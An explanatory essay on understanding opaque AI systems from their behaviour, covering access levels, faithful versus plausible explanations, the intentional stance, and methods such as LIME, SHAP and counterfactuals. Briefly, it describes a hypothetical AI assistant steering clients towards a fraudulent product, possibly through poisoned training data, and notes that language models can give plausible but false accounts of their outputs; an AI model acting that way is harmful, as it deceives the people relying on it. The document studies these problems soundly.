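# Understanding opaque AI systems through their behaviour: explanation, trust and responsibility

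## Opaque systems and the people who must make sense of them

A system is opaque to someone who cannot read or follow its internal workings. Much of today's artificial intelligence is opaque to the people who deal with it, including programs that score loan applications, recognise faces, play games, steer robots and write text. People who use these programs, or who live with the results, mostly have to judge them by their outputs. How much they can learn that way depends on who they are, what they have access to and what they want to know.

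These systems are opaque largely because of how people build them. *Solving the Black Box Problem*, by the philosopher Carlos Zednik, compares two ways of getting a computer to play chess. In the older one, a programmer writes down what grandmasters know about openings as explicit rules, and anyone who reads code can find the rule behind a given move. In machine learning, engineers choose a learning algorithm and feed it data, such as a database of expert games and their results. The algorithm then adjusts the program's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until the outputs fit the data, which produces a rule that nobody wrote.

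The makers of an AI system may be unable to say why it gave a particular output. This is partly because of size. Zednik describes networks with thousands or millions of units and connections (the largest now have far more), where any example in the data may have changed any parameter and the parameters interact nonlinearly. He thinks the deeper reason is that engineers have so little direct control over the individual values. They do not know which parameters the algorithm changed, when, or why. He sees this as an advantage as well as a drawback, because a program free of its engineers' preconceptions can find solutions they would never have tried.

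Engineers who have every parameter of a large network usually still cannot predict what it will do or change it efficiently. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) makes the same practical point about models that anyone can download and run, whose internals are open to inspection but hard to use.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank trains a model on the records of past borrowers: their income, age and home address, and whether they repaid on time. A new applicant's details go in and a number for financial risk comes out. For one applicant the number is 0.794. The bank's staff read that as high, and they refuse her the loan. (The loan-scoring model is Zednik's example too; he took it from Tomsett and colleagues, who used it in 2018 to sort out the different people around a learned system.)

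The applicant sees only one input, the form she filled in, and one output, the letter of refusal. She wants to know which of her details counted against her, whether the bank had them right, and what would have to be different for the answer to be yes. These are ordinary questions. *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?* (Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann, 2021) reviewed 222 papers, and the questions it collected included why a system did one thing and not another, what would happen if conditions changed, how fair the system was and whether to trust it.

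A developer can see all of a system's parameters, training records and code. He wants to know what to change when the scores come out wrong, and this access helps him less than one might expect. Zednik remarks that engineers with complete access are often the first to ask for better explanations.

An outside researcher is in a third position. Suppose the bank lets her submit invented applications and read the scores. She is more interested in patterns across many people than in any one refusal. For example, she may want to know whether the model has learned to link a foreign place of birth with high risk. She is not concerned with how the model stores that link.

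Opacity is therefore a relation between a system and a person. Zednik borrows this idea from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a system opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know everything relevant to explaining it. A bank teller may need to know only that the date of birth is entered year first and that the score comes out at the end, but the applicant lacks the knowledge she needs about the same model.

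### Secrecy, training and complexity

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity that people tend to confuse. The first is secrecy. A company may hide its model to protect it from competitors or to stop loan applicants from gaming their scores. The second is lack of technical training. Most applicants could not understand the model's code and mathematics even if the company published them. The third is complexity. A learned model can combine a great many variables at once in ways that match no human style of reasoning, so experts cannot follow it either. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and teaching or a good intermediary can make up for missing training, but these remedies do little about complexity.

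The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a bad risk using an automated credit score. The firm claimed trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the information she received, including a score, showed that she had very good credit standing. The Vienna court hearing the case took this as a clear sign that the firm's account did not match the facts.

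The European judges held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A company cannot automatically withhold information by claiming secrecy. It must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the interests on each side. Nor may the company simply hand over a formula, because that would not be an explanation she could understand. The judgment thus deals with secrecy and lack of training, but hardly with complexity. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the firm should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her on each factor and the ranges behind those values. That list is sensible for a scorecard, but for a network with millions of parameters, the formula would be the network itself.

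### What a person can get at

People who test AI systems usually classify access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) defines these levels by what an investigator can obtain, regardless of the investigator's job. Black-box access covers inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. Grey-box access covers records associated with a deployed model, such as logs and standing instructions, but not the model's internals. White-box access includes the parameters and the training data.

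The meaning of "grey-box" varies. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use it for a limited view of a model's internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code and company documents. A person may have this access with or without the other kinds.

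In the loan case, the developer has white-box access. The researcher has black-box access, meaning that she can only give the system inputs and see its outputs. The applicant has even less access, because she cannot test how the system would respond if her salary were higher.

How firmly investigators can establish what went wrong depends on their access to the system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine an AI assistant at a financial advice firm that begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that made the underlying model can test whether someone poisoned its training data. The advice firm can check its logs and rerun the parts it controls. A regulator with only the outputs has to test the system from outside, perhaps by building a second model that imitates it, and its conclusion will be less certain. The regulator's tests may also go out of date, because the provider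 can update the model without telling anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that access is often incomplete in practice, since an investigator may have the parameters without the training data, or the logs without the instructions.

Outsiders often have only black-box access, even when the stakes are high. Charnock and colleagues report that independent evaluators who test leading models for dangerous abilities often get no deeper access, little technical information, and days instead of weeks to work. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Some evaluators have had more access, but according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers still decide how deep it goes.

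### The black box before AI

Electrical engineers met this problem long before anyone trained a neural network. An engineer receives a sealed box with terminals and must work out what he can about its contents by applying any voltages he likes to the inputs and reading the outputs. In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), turned this into a general theory. The investigator records inputs and outputs over time, and everything anyone can learn about the box is derived from that record. Regularities in the record allow prediction. If the same input produces different outputs at different times, the investigator can look for a variable he has missed, or look for stable averages instead of predicting single outcomes. Ashby also saw that the method cannot determine which mechanism is inside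 the box. For example, a box might conduct current only when two relays are both switched on. Two contacts wired in a row would do that, but so would an unlimited number of other circuits, and no test at the terminals can tell them apart. Similarly, two loan models could give identical scores to every applicant a researcher might invent and still compute those scores differently.

### Explanations that behaviour can check

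Ashby's limit still allows a great deal of explanation. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* that researchers often use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably. A few narrower terms are more useful.

A behavioural explanation is a claim about what makes a system act as it does. People can check it by observing the system's behaviour, and it doesn't describe the internal computation. An example is "The model scored her as a high risk because her income is low." An account of the internal computation would instead trace the income figure through the network and identify the intermediate quantities that carry it to the score. Drawing on the neuroscientist David Marr, Zednik similarly separates questions about what a system does and why from questions about how and where it does it. He assigns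 the "why" questions to the applicant and the regulator. Answering them involves examining how the system's inputs and outputs correspond to features of the world, and may not require looking inside the system.

Correct outputs alone do not explain why a system produced them. Zednik retells an old story, probably apocryphal, about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. The friendly tanks were all photographed in sunshine and the enemy ones under cloud, and the network was distinguishing sunny scenes from cloudy ones. It did well on those photographs, but one picture of a friendly tank on a cloudy day would have revealed the problem.

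A counterfactual test changes one part of an input and runs the system again to see whether the output changes. For example, a researcher could raise a refused applicant's income on the form, leave everything else alone and resubmit it. If the refusal turns into an approval, income made a difference in this case. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the Austrian judgment, mentions a similar approach as a suitable form of explanation: telling people how far different data would have led to a different result.

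American applicants may get less. The US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, says in its official interpretation of the lending rules that a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. But America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out that the lender need not say how or why a factor counted. A notice may list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, so the applicant has to guess which way the factor counted.

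Simulatability is how well an observer with an explanation can predict a system's output on new or altered inputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions from Hase and Bansal (2020). In forward simulation, the observer gets an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the observer first sees the original input and output (for example, an application and its refusal) along with the explanation, and then predicts the output for a changed input.

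Observers can often guess right with no explanation at all. If the bank refuses nine applicants in ten, someone who always answers "refused" will score 90%. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the observer predict twice:

ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)

ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

Here x is the original input, y the model's output for it, x′ the altered input, e the explanation and P the observer. If the second prediction matches the model's actual output on x′ more often than the first, the explanation has helped. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also compares predictions with a baseline made without explanations, to isolate what the explanation adds.

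A faithful explanation identifies what actually caused the output. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines a plausible explanation as one that seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it is correct. Suppose the refusal letter gives insufficient income as the reason, which most readers would accept. If the researcher then doubles the income and the score doesn't change, but a new home address lowers it sharply, the letter's explanation was plausible but unfaithful.

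Faithfulness comes in degrees, and a test of it must be one the explanation could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes the first point from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) and argues for the second. Asking readers whether they find an explanation convincing does not meet this standard. The paper cites a cruder check by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in which the model's parameters are randomly scrambled to see whether the explanation method still produces the same explanation. If it does, the explanation did not depend on the model's parameters.

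*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a view on which simulatability is a special case of faithfulness, with a person or a language model doing the predicting. Still, an observer can predict a model well from an unfaithful explanation. For example, if poorer applicants mostly live in the same few districts, an observer who believes the model relies on income will predict it well even when it actually relies on address. The error shows only when the model is given a well-paid applicant from one of those districts, either a real one or one the researcher has invented.

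### Explaining, trusting and answering for the result

The refused loan raises problems of explanation, trust and responsibility. Someone owes the applicant an explanation, and she needs a way to tell a faithful one from one that is only plausible. The bank's staff have to decide how far to trust the score, meaning how willing they are to depend on it when a mistake would harm them or the applicant. They may base that decision on the score's past record, without any explanation. If the refusal was wrong, someone has to take responsibility for it, even though the employee who signed the letter could not see the reasons and the developer did not choose the parameters that produced the score.

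## How people explain what a machine did

People usually explain what a machine did by saying what it was trying to do. They might say that the car slowed down to let a cyclist pass, or that the chess program gave up a knight to get at the king. People also talk this way about things far simpler than computers. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box. Most viewers described the shapes as characters with aims and quarrels.

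This habit suits opaque systems because it requires no access to their internals. It is harder to establish whether the habit produces good explanations. Researchers have mostly asked people which explanations they like, and have less often checked whether the explanations help anyone predict what the machine will do next.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett treats talk of goals and beliefs as one of three strategies, or "stances", for predicting what a thing will do. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, applies these stances to learned systems. Someone taking the physical stance works from the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up, which is possible in principle for anything but usually far too laborious. Someone taking the design stance relies on what the thing is for, and can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing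 how it works. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. Suppose it has thirty legal moves. People can predict its choice by assuming that it "knows" the rules and the position and "wants" to win, ranking the moves from wisest to most foolish, and expecting one of the top four. This is much easier than tracing electrons through the circuits or following millions of lines of code. It doesn't identify the exact move, but it rules out most of the alternatives with very little effort. Dennett calls something an intentional system if people can usefully predict a wide range of its behaviour in this way.

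The strategy depends on knowing the machine's goal and recognising a good way to reach it. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously*, discusses AlphaGo, the program that played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Lee could not predict its moves from its code, so he had to ask what a rational opponent would do. One of AlphaGo's moves surprised him because it looked irrational. He was right that the program was playing to win, but he could not work out from that which moves would win.

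Explanations of this kind are behavioural. If a car stopped to let pedestrians cross, it should also stop for pedestrians at other crossings, and drive through when the crossing is empty.

### Reasons and causes

In the psychologist Bertram Malle's account of how people explain each other's behaviour, they first judge whether the person acted intentionally. Experiments he published with Joshua Knobe in 1997 showed that people call an act intentional only if the person had skill and awareness, as well as wanting the result and bringing it about. In Bridewell's example, a beginner at darts who aims at the bullseye and hits it once in three throws was probably just lucky. Awareness can be missing too. Suppose Amelia decides to give away her old coat but can't find it. She takes a box of other things to the donation centre, not knowing that her mother has already packed the coat in it. She intended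 to donate the coat and did, but she didn't know she was doing so.

People explain behaviour they judge unintentional by its causes, as in "he slipped because the floor was wet", but they explain intentional behaviour mainly by the agent's reasons. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues list Malle's three kinds of reason: desires, beliefs and "valuings" (likes and dislikes). For example, someone might walk to a café because she wants coffee, believes the café is open and dislikes the office coffee.

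People can then ask where the reasons came from, or what allowed the act to succeed. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, adapt these parts of Malle's account using the example of a bank robber. He robbed the bank because he needed money, and he needed money because of an illness. He got away with it because the alarm was faulty, which had nothing to do with his reasons.

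The same scheme fits a machine well. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on its camera made it misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, so it drove at 50, hit a bump it couldn't detect and left the road. An observer could say that the car "believed" the limit was 50. The debris explains that belief, but the bump explains only the crash, because the car would have misread the sign on a smooth road too.

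In 2017 Maartje de Graaf and Malle argued that machines should explain themselves the way people do. People ascribe human-like traits to artificial agents, so they will expect the kind of explanation they would get from a person. De Graaf and Malle thought that people would also need such explanations to calibrate their trust, trusting a machine more where it does well and less where it does badly.

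Their 2019 study compared how people explain the behaviour of robots and of humans. People used the same basic kinds of explanation for both, including beliefs and desires, though in somewhat different proportions. In another experiment, 90 people read about eight behaviours, performed by either a person or a humanoid robot, and made similar judgements about how intentional the behaviours were in both cases. These results support the claim about what people expect, but they do not show that a robot's behaviour follows from anything like a belief.

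### Why this and not that

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to identify other regular features of everyday explanations. He thought AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good.

His first finding is that people ask why one thing happened and not another. The loan applicant may want to know why the bank refused her instead of approving her, or why it refused her when it approved her brother. Low income might answer the first question, but it can't answer the second if her brother earns the same.

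People also expect the explainer to select one or two causes from many, and various biases affect the selection. People find causes more satisfying than probabilities. If the bank tells the loan applicant that people in her district often default, she will want to know why. Finally, Miller sees explanation as part of a conversation, in which the explainer takes account of what the other person already believes.

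A small survey about a kitchen robot shows why selection matters. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, described several situations to 33 people from universities. In one, the user asks the robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher first and opens it. Participants rated how useful various explanations would be, from 1 to 5. Stating the robot's overall goal scored only 1.59. A long list of its current beliefs scored 3.88, and the few circumstances that mattered to the action scored 4.38. (The robot could not open the dishwasher with its hands full.)

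The low score for the goal makes sense, since the user had set the goal but didn't know the fact that made the detour sensible. Surprise also made people want an explanation, with each extra point on a five-point scale roughly tripling the odds that they would ask for one.

Comparisons also seem to help. Winikoff and colleagues asked 109 people to rank five explanations for a choice of where to get coffee. Participants preferred the explanation that the coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's over one that gave the goal and the beliefs that made the choice possible. In a second survey, about a software assistant, the strongest predictor of a high ranking was whether the explanation included valuings, or statements of what the assistant preferred. This fits Miller's first finding, because stating a preference for one option over another directly answers the question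 "Why this and not that?"

### Fourteen driving scenes

Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment on explanations of driving, reported in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*. They made 14 animated clips, 5 to 15 seconds long, showing traffic from above with one car in blue. In one clip the blue car slows before a right turn because a building blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians at a crossing. In another it brakes sharply when a ball rolls into the road, and a child follows.

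In the first study, 54 people watched seven clips each. They knew where the blue car was heading, and they responded in their own words to four requests:

| Request | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| Descriptive | A description of the blue car's actions |
| Purpose-based ("teleological") | Why the car took these actions over others to reach its goal |
| Mechanistic | How the scene influenced the car to take these actions |
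| Counterfactual | Changes to the scene that would make the car act differently |

The researchers told half the participants that the blue car was a self-driving car. For the other half they called it simply a car.

In the second study, 382 other people each watched one clip and rated 13 of the explanations written for it, other than plain descriptions. They judged how satisfying, complete and detailed each explanation was on five-point scales, and the researchers averaged these scores to measure its quality.

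Purpose-based explanations scored an estimated 0.09 higher than counterfactual ones (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13), but mechanistic explanations had a similar advantage of 0.10 (0.05 to 0.14). Length does not account for the result, because raters generally preferred longer explanations, and the counterfactual ones scored lowest despite being the longest on average.

The better evidence that purpose matters comes from the raters' judgments of what the explanations contained. Whatever kind of explanation the writer had been asked for, raters gave higher scores to explanations they thought dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions. That judgment was the best predictor both of an explanation's rated quality and of whether raters felt it told them when to trust the car. However, this is a correlation, and the same people gave both scores, so a rater who liked an explanation may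 have scored it higher on everything.

People also mentioned purpose without being asked. Of 361 responses to the request for a plain description, 138 (38%) included phrases such as "waited to" or "in order to". Of the explanations that were rated, 73% combined at least two types.

Calling the car self-driving made no detectable difference to the quality scores or to how much purpose raters saw in the explanations. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people are as ready to use mental language for automated cars as for human drivers. But the label varied only for the writers. The raters' questions always referred to a self-driving car, so the experiment shows more about how people write explanations than about whether they judge explanations of humans and machines by the same standard.

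The researchers hadn't told the raters where the car was going, so an explanation that named its goal could give them new information. In the kitchen, naming the goal told the robot's user what he had just asked for. This may be why explanations that named a goal did well for the car and badly for the kitchen robot.

The study also does not show whether the preferred explanations were true, because the cars were animations with no driving system whose reasons could be checked. Gyevnar and colleagues did not test whether purpose-based explanations help people predict a car's behaviour, which they call an open question. All their participants were in the United States and most could drive, so people may want different explanations from a system in a less familiar field, such as warehouse management.

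### When counterfactuals do better

Counterfactual explanations had done better in earlier work on simpler systems. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) invented an app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It used the person's weight, units drunk, time spent drinking, gender and whether they had eaten. Other participants saw the same cases presented as decisions about chemical safety, a subject they were unlikely to know.

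In the first experiment, 177 people studied 16 of the app's decisions. Some got counterfactual explanations, for example that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more, while others got matching causal ones, such as that Zoe was under the limit because she drank little. Participants rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful, but the two groups did equally well when they then had to predict the app's decisions in 16 new cases, a direct test of simulatability. Average accuracy was 66% for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, where guessing would give 50%.

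In the second experiment, 173 new participants said whether they themselves would be prepared to drive, or to handle the chemical, given the facts in each case. This time counterfactual explanations modestly improved their choices, which matched the app's decisions more often. Counterfactuals helped more when the right answer was "safe", and causal explanations helped more when it was "unsafe".

Several things could explain why counterfactuals did better than other explanations here but worse in the driving study. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that the result depends on the system. The alcohol app applies a fixed formula to five facts, and Celar and Byrne chose cases close to the limit, where a small change could reverse the decision. "If she had drunk more" therefore describes a change that would alter the answer. A car in traffic responds to several other road users at once, and people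 may find it more natural to treat it as an agent with a goal.

The two studies also used different counterfactuals. Celar and Byrne wrote theirs to match the causal explanations in content. Gyevnar and colleagues collected theirs from ordinary people, asking them for changes to the scene and not for an explanation of what the car did. Some of the answers explained very little, such as the suggestion that the car could have kept going and perhaps hit the people walking. A counterfactual can express a purpose, as in "if the car hadn't stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians", but the request in the driving study steered people away from that form. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and they don't show that people prefer purposes to counterfactuals in general.

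Celar and Byrne also tried an app that got every decision wrong. Participants saw 16 wrong decisions about alcohol and then predicted more of them. They were right only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing, compared with 52% for the unfamiliar chemicals. Celar and Byrne think that people relied on their own knowledge of drinking and predicted the correct answer, although they had just watched the app give incorrect ones. The intentional stance probably has the same weakness. People who assume that a system is competent will mispredict it when it isn't, and they may be most confident in the fields they know best.

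### Beliefs without minds

Zerilli defends explaining machine decisions in terms of beliefs and desires, particularly where the decisions affect people's rights, as in parole or lending. He wants explanations that let people assess whether a decision was justified, and he argues that a brief explanation that reliably predicts what the system does is often enough for this.

Zerilli begins with how people treat human officials. When a council bans tall buildings, knowing the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority is much more useful than scanning the members' brains to find out why they voted as they did. People accept reasons from judges and councillors even though nobody can follow the workings of a brain in detail. He thinks a machine doing an official's job should meet the same standard, unless there is a special reason to demand more.

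The reasons people attribute to a machine must still predict its behaviour. Take a neural network that scores prisoners for their risk of reoffending. Its "beliefs" include the facts about a particular prisoner and the generalisations it learned in training. Suppose one generalisation is that prisoners over 21 with an offence rated above 8 for seriousness are high-risk, and the others concern a long criminal record and bad behaviour. Someone who knows these rules can predict that the network will classify a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence rated 7 as low-risk. Real systems can be nearly this simple from the outside. Zerilli cites work by Dressel and Farid (2018) showing that age and number of previous convictions were enough to predict the scores of an American risk tool that used 137 variables.

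Knowing what a machine "believes" can also be enough reason to reject its decision. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues showed that a network trained to tell wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background. Once people know that the network "believes" snow indicates a wolf, they can see that its classification is unjustified without an account of its parameters.

Zerilli means that something in the network plays the role in explaining its behaviour that a belief plays in explaining a person's, not that the network literally has beliefs. He admits that the desires in such explanations are rather trivial, since the risk tool "wants" only to assign risk scores. The beliefs therefore provide nearly all of the explanation, and one can restate them without psychology, for example by saying that snow makes the network more likely to answer "wolf". Zerilli accepts that explanations without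 mental language are just as good if they are equally brief and predictive, so his argument is a better defence of short, testable explanations than of mental language.

Zerilli accepts some explanations that predict a model's outputs well without being faithful to how it works. He considers a risk model that uses age and criminal history but not race. If age and criminal history are correlated with race, an explanation that cites race may predict the scores well. He calls such an explanation somewhat misleading but valuable, because it draws attention to a real pattern. But it matters a great deal to a prisoner challenging the decision whether the model used race itself or something correlated with it.

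He accepts that deeper explanations are sometimes necessary. Engineers need them to repair faults, and people may need more information when a system relies on a correlation that makes no sense to them. In one model, asthma was associated with better recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treated patients with asthma more aggressively. A doctor told only that the model "believed" asthma was a good sign would not have known whether to act on it.

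Zerilli also assumes that these systems are too simple to have hidden motives, so observers can take their reasons at face value. This assumption is reasonable for a network that outputs a risk score, but much less safe for language models, which can give plausible but false accounts of their own outputs.

### The charge of anthropomorphism

The main objection to describing machines in mental language is that it gives people false beliefs about them. If an engineer says that a robot wants to help, the listener may conclude that it has feelings, or that it will behave as a helpful person would. Experts can make this mistake too. Jacovi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ehsan and colleagues in which computer science students, like people without that training, attributed human-like mental abilities to AI based on its explanations. The effect was stronger when the explanations were in ordinary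 language.

People can use mental language about a machine without believing it has a mind. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, notes that, on Dennett's account, a person can ascribe beliefs to a robot without supposing that those beliefs really exist. Similarly, people say that a car doesn't want to start, but hardly any of them think it has desires. Counting how often people use words like "want" therefore can't show how many of them mistakenly believe a machine has a mind. Datteri notes that few studies of human-robot interaction have set out to ask people whether they think robots have minds.

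People's expectations about a machine's behaviour are easier to test than their attributions of mental states to it, and they matter more to someone deciding whether to depend on it. Datteri (2026) argues that researchers should ask whether people attribute beliefs and desires to a robot, and also whether they assume that these states will rationally influence what it does. A pedestrian who thinks that an automated car wants to avoid hurting her may step into the road because she expects it to stop.

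Bridewell's criticism is about what people expect when they say that someone intends to do something. A person who intends to fetch a book from a locked room will look for the key, ask for help or try another door. Someone who hears that a robot "intends" to fetch the book will expect the same persistence, but the robot may simply stop at the door. Even systems designed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions may have only a few of the features that people associate with those words. Bridewell would like engineers to build systems that meet more of these expectations. Until they do, an explanation that cites an intention can be correct about one action but still lead people to expect the wrong behaviour afterwards.

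Mental language may also shift attention away from the people in charge. Gyevnar and colleagues, who otherwise recommend purpose-based explanations, warn that a company could play down its own part in an accident by describing its car's choices as if a person had made them. Explaining the car's behaviour is a separate problem from deciding who is to blame.

### When readers supply the reasons

Avoiding mental language would not remove the difficulty, because people can read reasons into explanations that contain none. Jacovi and colleagues examine what several common explanation methods leave the reader to guess. Their examples are hypothetical, so they show how people could misread an explanation, but not how often they do.

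Suppose a program classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative. It rates "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and an explanation method highlights the word "Mexican". The highlighting shows that the word mattered, but not which meaning the program responded to or what edit to the review would have changed the rating. One reader may think the program is responding to a nationality, and another to a type of food. Both have inferred a reason from the highlighted word, and at least one of them will wrongly predict how the program rates the next review.

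Other methods show the reader an example from the training data that influenced the output. A program might wrongly classify a lion as a non-carnivore and show a picture of a tiger as its explanation. To the reader, the picture could mean either that the program treated the two animals alike, or that the tiger shows what a carnivore looks like and the lion failed to match it.

A third group of methods searches inside the model for concepts people can recognise. Such a method might indicate that the concept "whiskers" contributed to classifying a cat as a carnivore. Most readers would assume that the program had detected the cat's whiskers, but blades of grass in the background might have triggered the concept instead. The program would then also classify other animals standing in long grass as carnivores. So even access to a model's internals doesn't stop people from filling gaps in the explanation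 with reasons that would make sense for a human.

Jacovi and colleagues call an explanation successful if it leaves the reader with an understanding that further observations don't contradict. On this definition, faithfulness helps but isn't strictly necessary. Success therefore depends on how hard anyone looks for contradictions, because a wrong interpretation can fit a few easy cases. They recommend explaining what influenced the system, how the system interpreted it and what would have changed the result. They also want readers to be able to test their own interpretations. Someone who thinks nationality affects the review program's ratings can replace "Mexican" with "Indian", then with "fish", and see whether the rating changes.

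## Explaining an output by changing the input

Replacing "Mexican" with "Indian" in a restaurant review is an easy test because the reader already suspects one word. A loan form may have dozens of entries and a photograph has millions of pixels, so someone has to decide which changes to try and how to summarise the results. Several methods automate this. LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered inputs. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the input's features, such as income or age. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have reversed the decision. All three need only black-box access.

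### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one input, much as a short stretch of a curve looks nearly straight.

To explain the rating of a review, LIME deletes words at random to make thousands of variants and runs the opaque model on each one. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, counting variants close to the original review for more. The linear model is limited to a handful of words so that a person can understand it, and it gives each of them a positive or negative weight. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

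In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model, the sum runs over the variants z, π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets further from the original input, and Ω(g) is a penalty for the complexity of g. The first part favours a g that matches the opaque model near the original input, and the second favours a short one.

Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out two weaknesses in their method. First, some behaviour can't be described in terms of the chosen pieces. For example, no list of patches will explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro". Second, if the model's behaviour is very irregular even close to the input, no linear model will fit it well. The user can still measure how well the linear model fits, since the outputs for all the variants are available.

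In their best-known experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky.

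At first, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned that it might be using snow or the background. After seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it, and 25 mentioned the snow.

This was good early evidence that an explanation can reveal a fault and reduce unwarranted trust in a system. But the study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without the explanation, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. The fault was also unusually easy to recognise once the right patch was visible, and the students did not have to predict the classifier's answers to new photographs.

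### Shapley values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, a method taken from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a team's earnings fairly among its members. SHAP treats the features as the team members and the model's score as their earnings.

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant an approval score of 0.9. The score would be 0.2 if the model knew neither her income nor her debt, 0.5 if it knew only her income, and 0.3 if it knew only her debt. How much of the result is due to her income? It adds 0.3 if it comes first, but 0.6 if the model already has her debt. The Shapley value is the average over every order in which the facts could arrive:

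| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Debt, then income | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The two values add up to 0.7, which is the whole distance from 0.2 to 0.9. For any number of features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where F is the set of all features, φᵢ is the value for feature i, and the sum runs over every set S of the other features. The second bracket is the amount that feature i adds once the model knows S. The first is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. In the loan example both shares are one half.

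Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills in an "unknown" feature with values from other people's records and averages the results. The number of possible sets of features also doubles with each new feature, reaching 32,768 with 15 features, so the usual software estimates SHAP values from a sample of these sets.

The main argument for SHAP is a theorem about methods that explain an output by giving each feature a number and adding the numbers up. Lundberg and Lee set three conditions for such methods. The numbers must add up to the model's actual output, and a missing feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, that feature's number must not fall. They proved that only Shapley values meet all three conditions. LIME with linear models is also a method of this kind, and Lundberg and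 Lee worked out how to weight its variants of the input so that it produces Shapley values. LIME's original weights don't produce them, so its explanations can break at least one of the conditions.

### Counterfactual explanations

A refused applicant may care less about how much each input contributed to the decision than about what would get her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling her what would have changed the decision. In their example, the bank refused someone who earned £30,000 a year and would have lent to them if they had earned £45,000. Such an explanation states which values produced the score and which other values would have produced a different one, with everything else unchanged. Wachter and her colleagues hoped this would help people understand a decision, contest it, or do better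 next time. The bank would not have to reveal how its model works.

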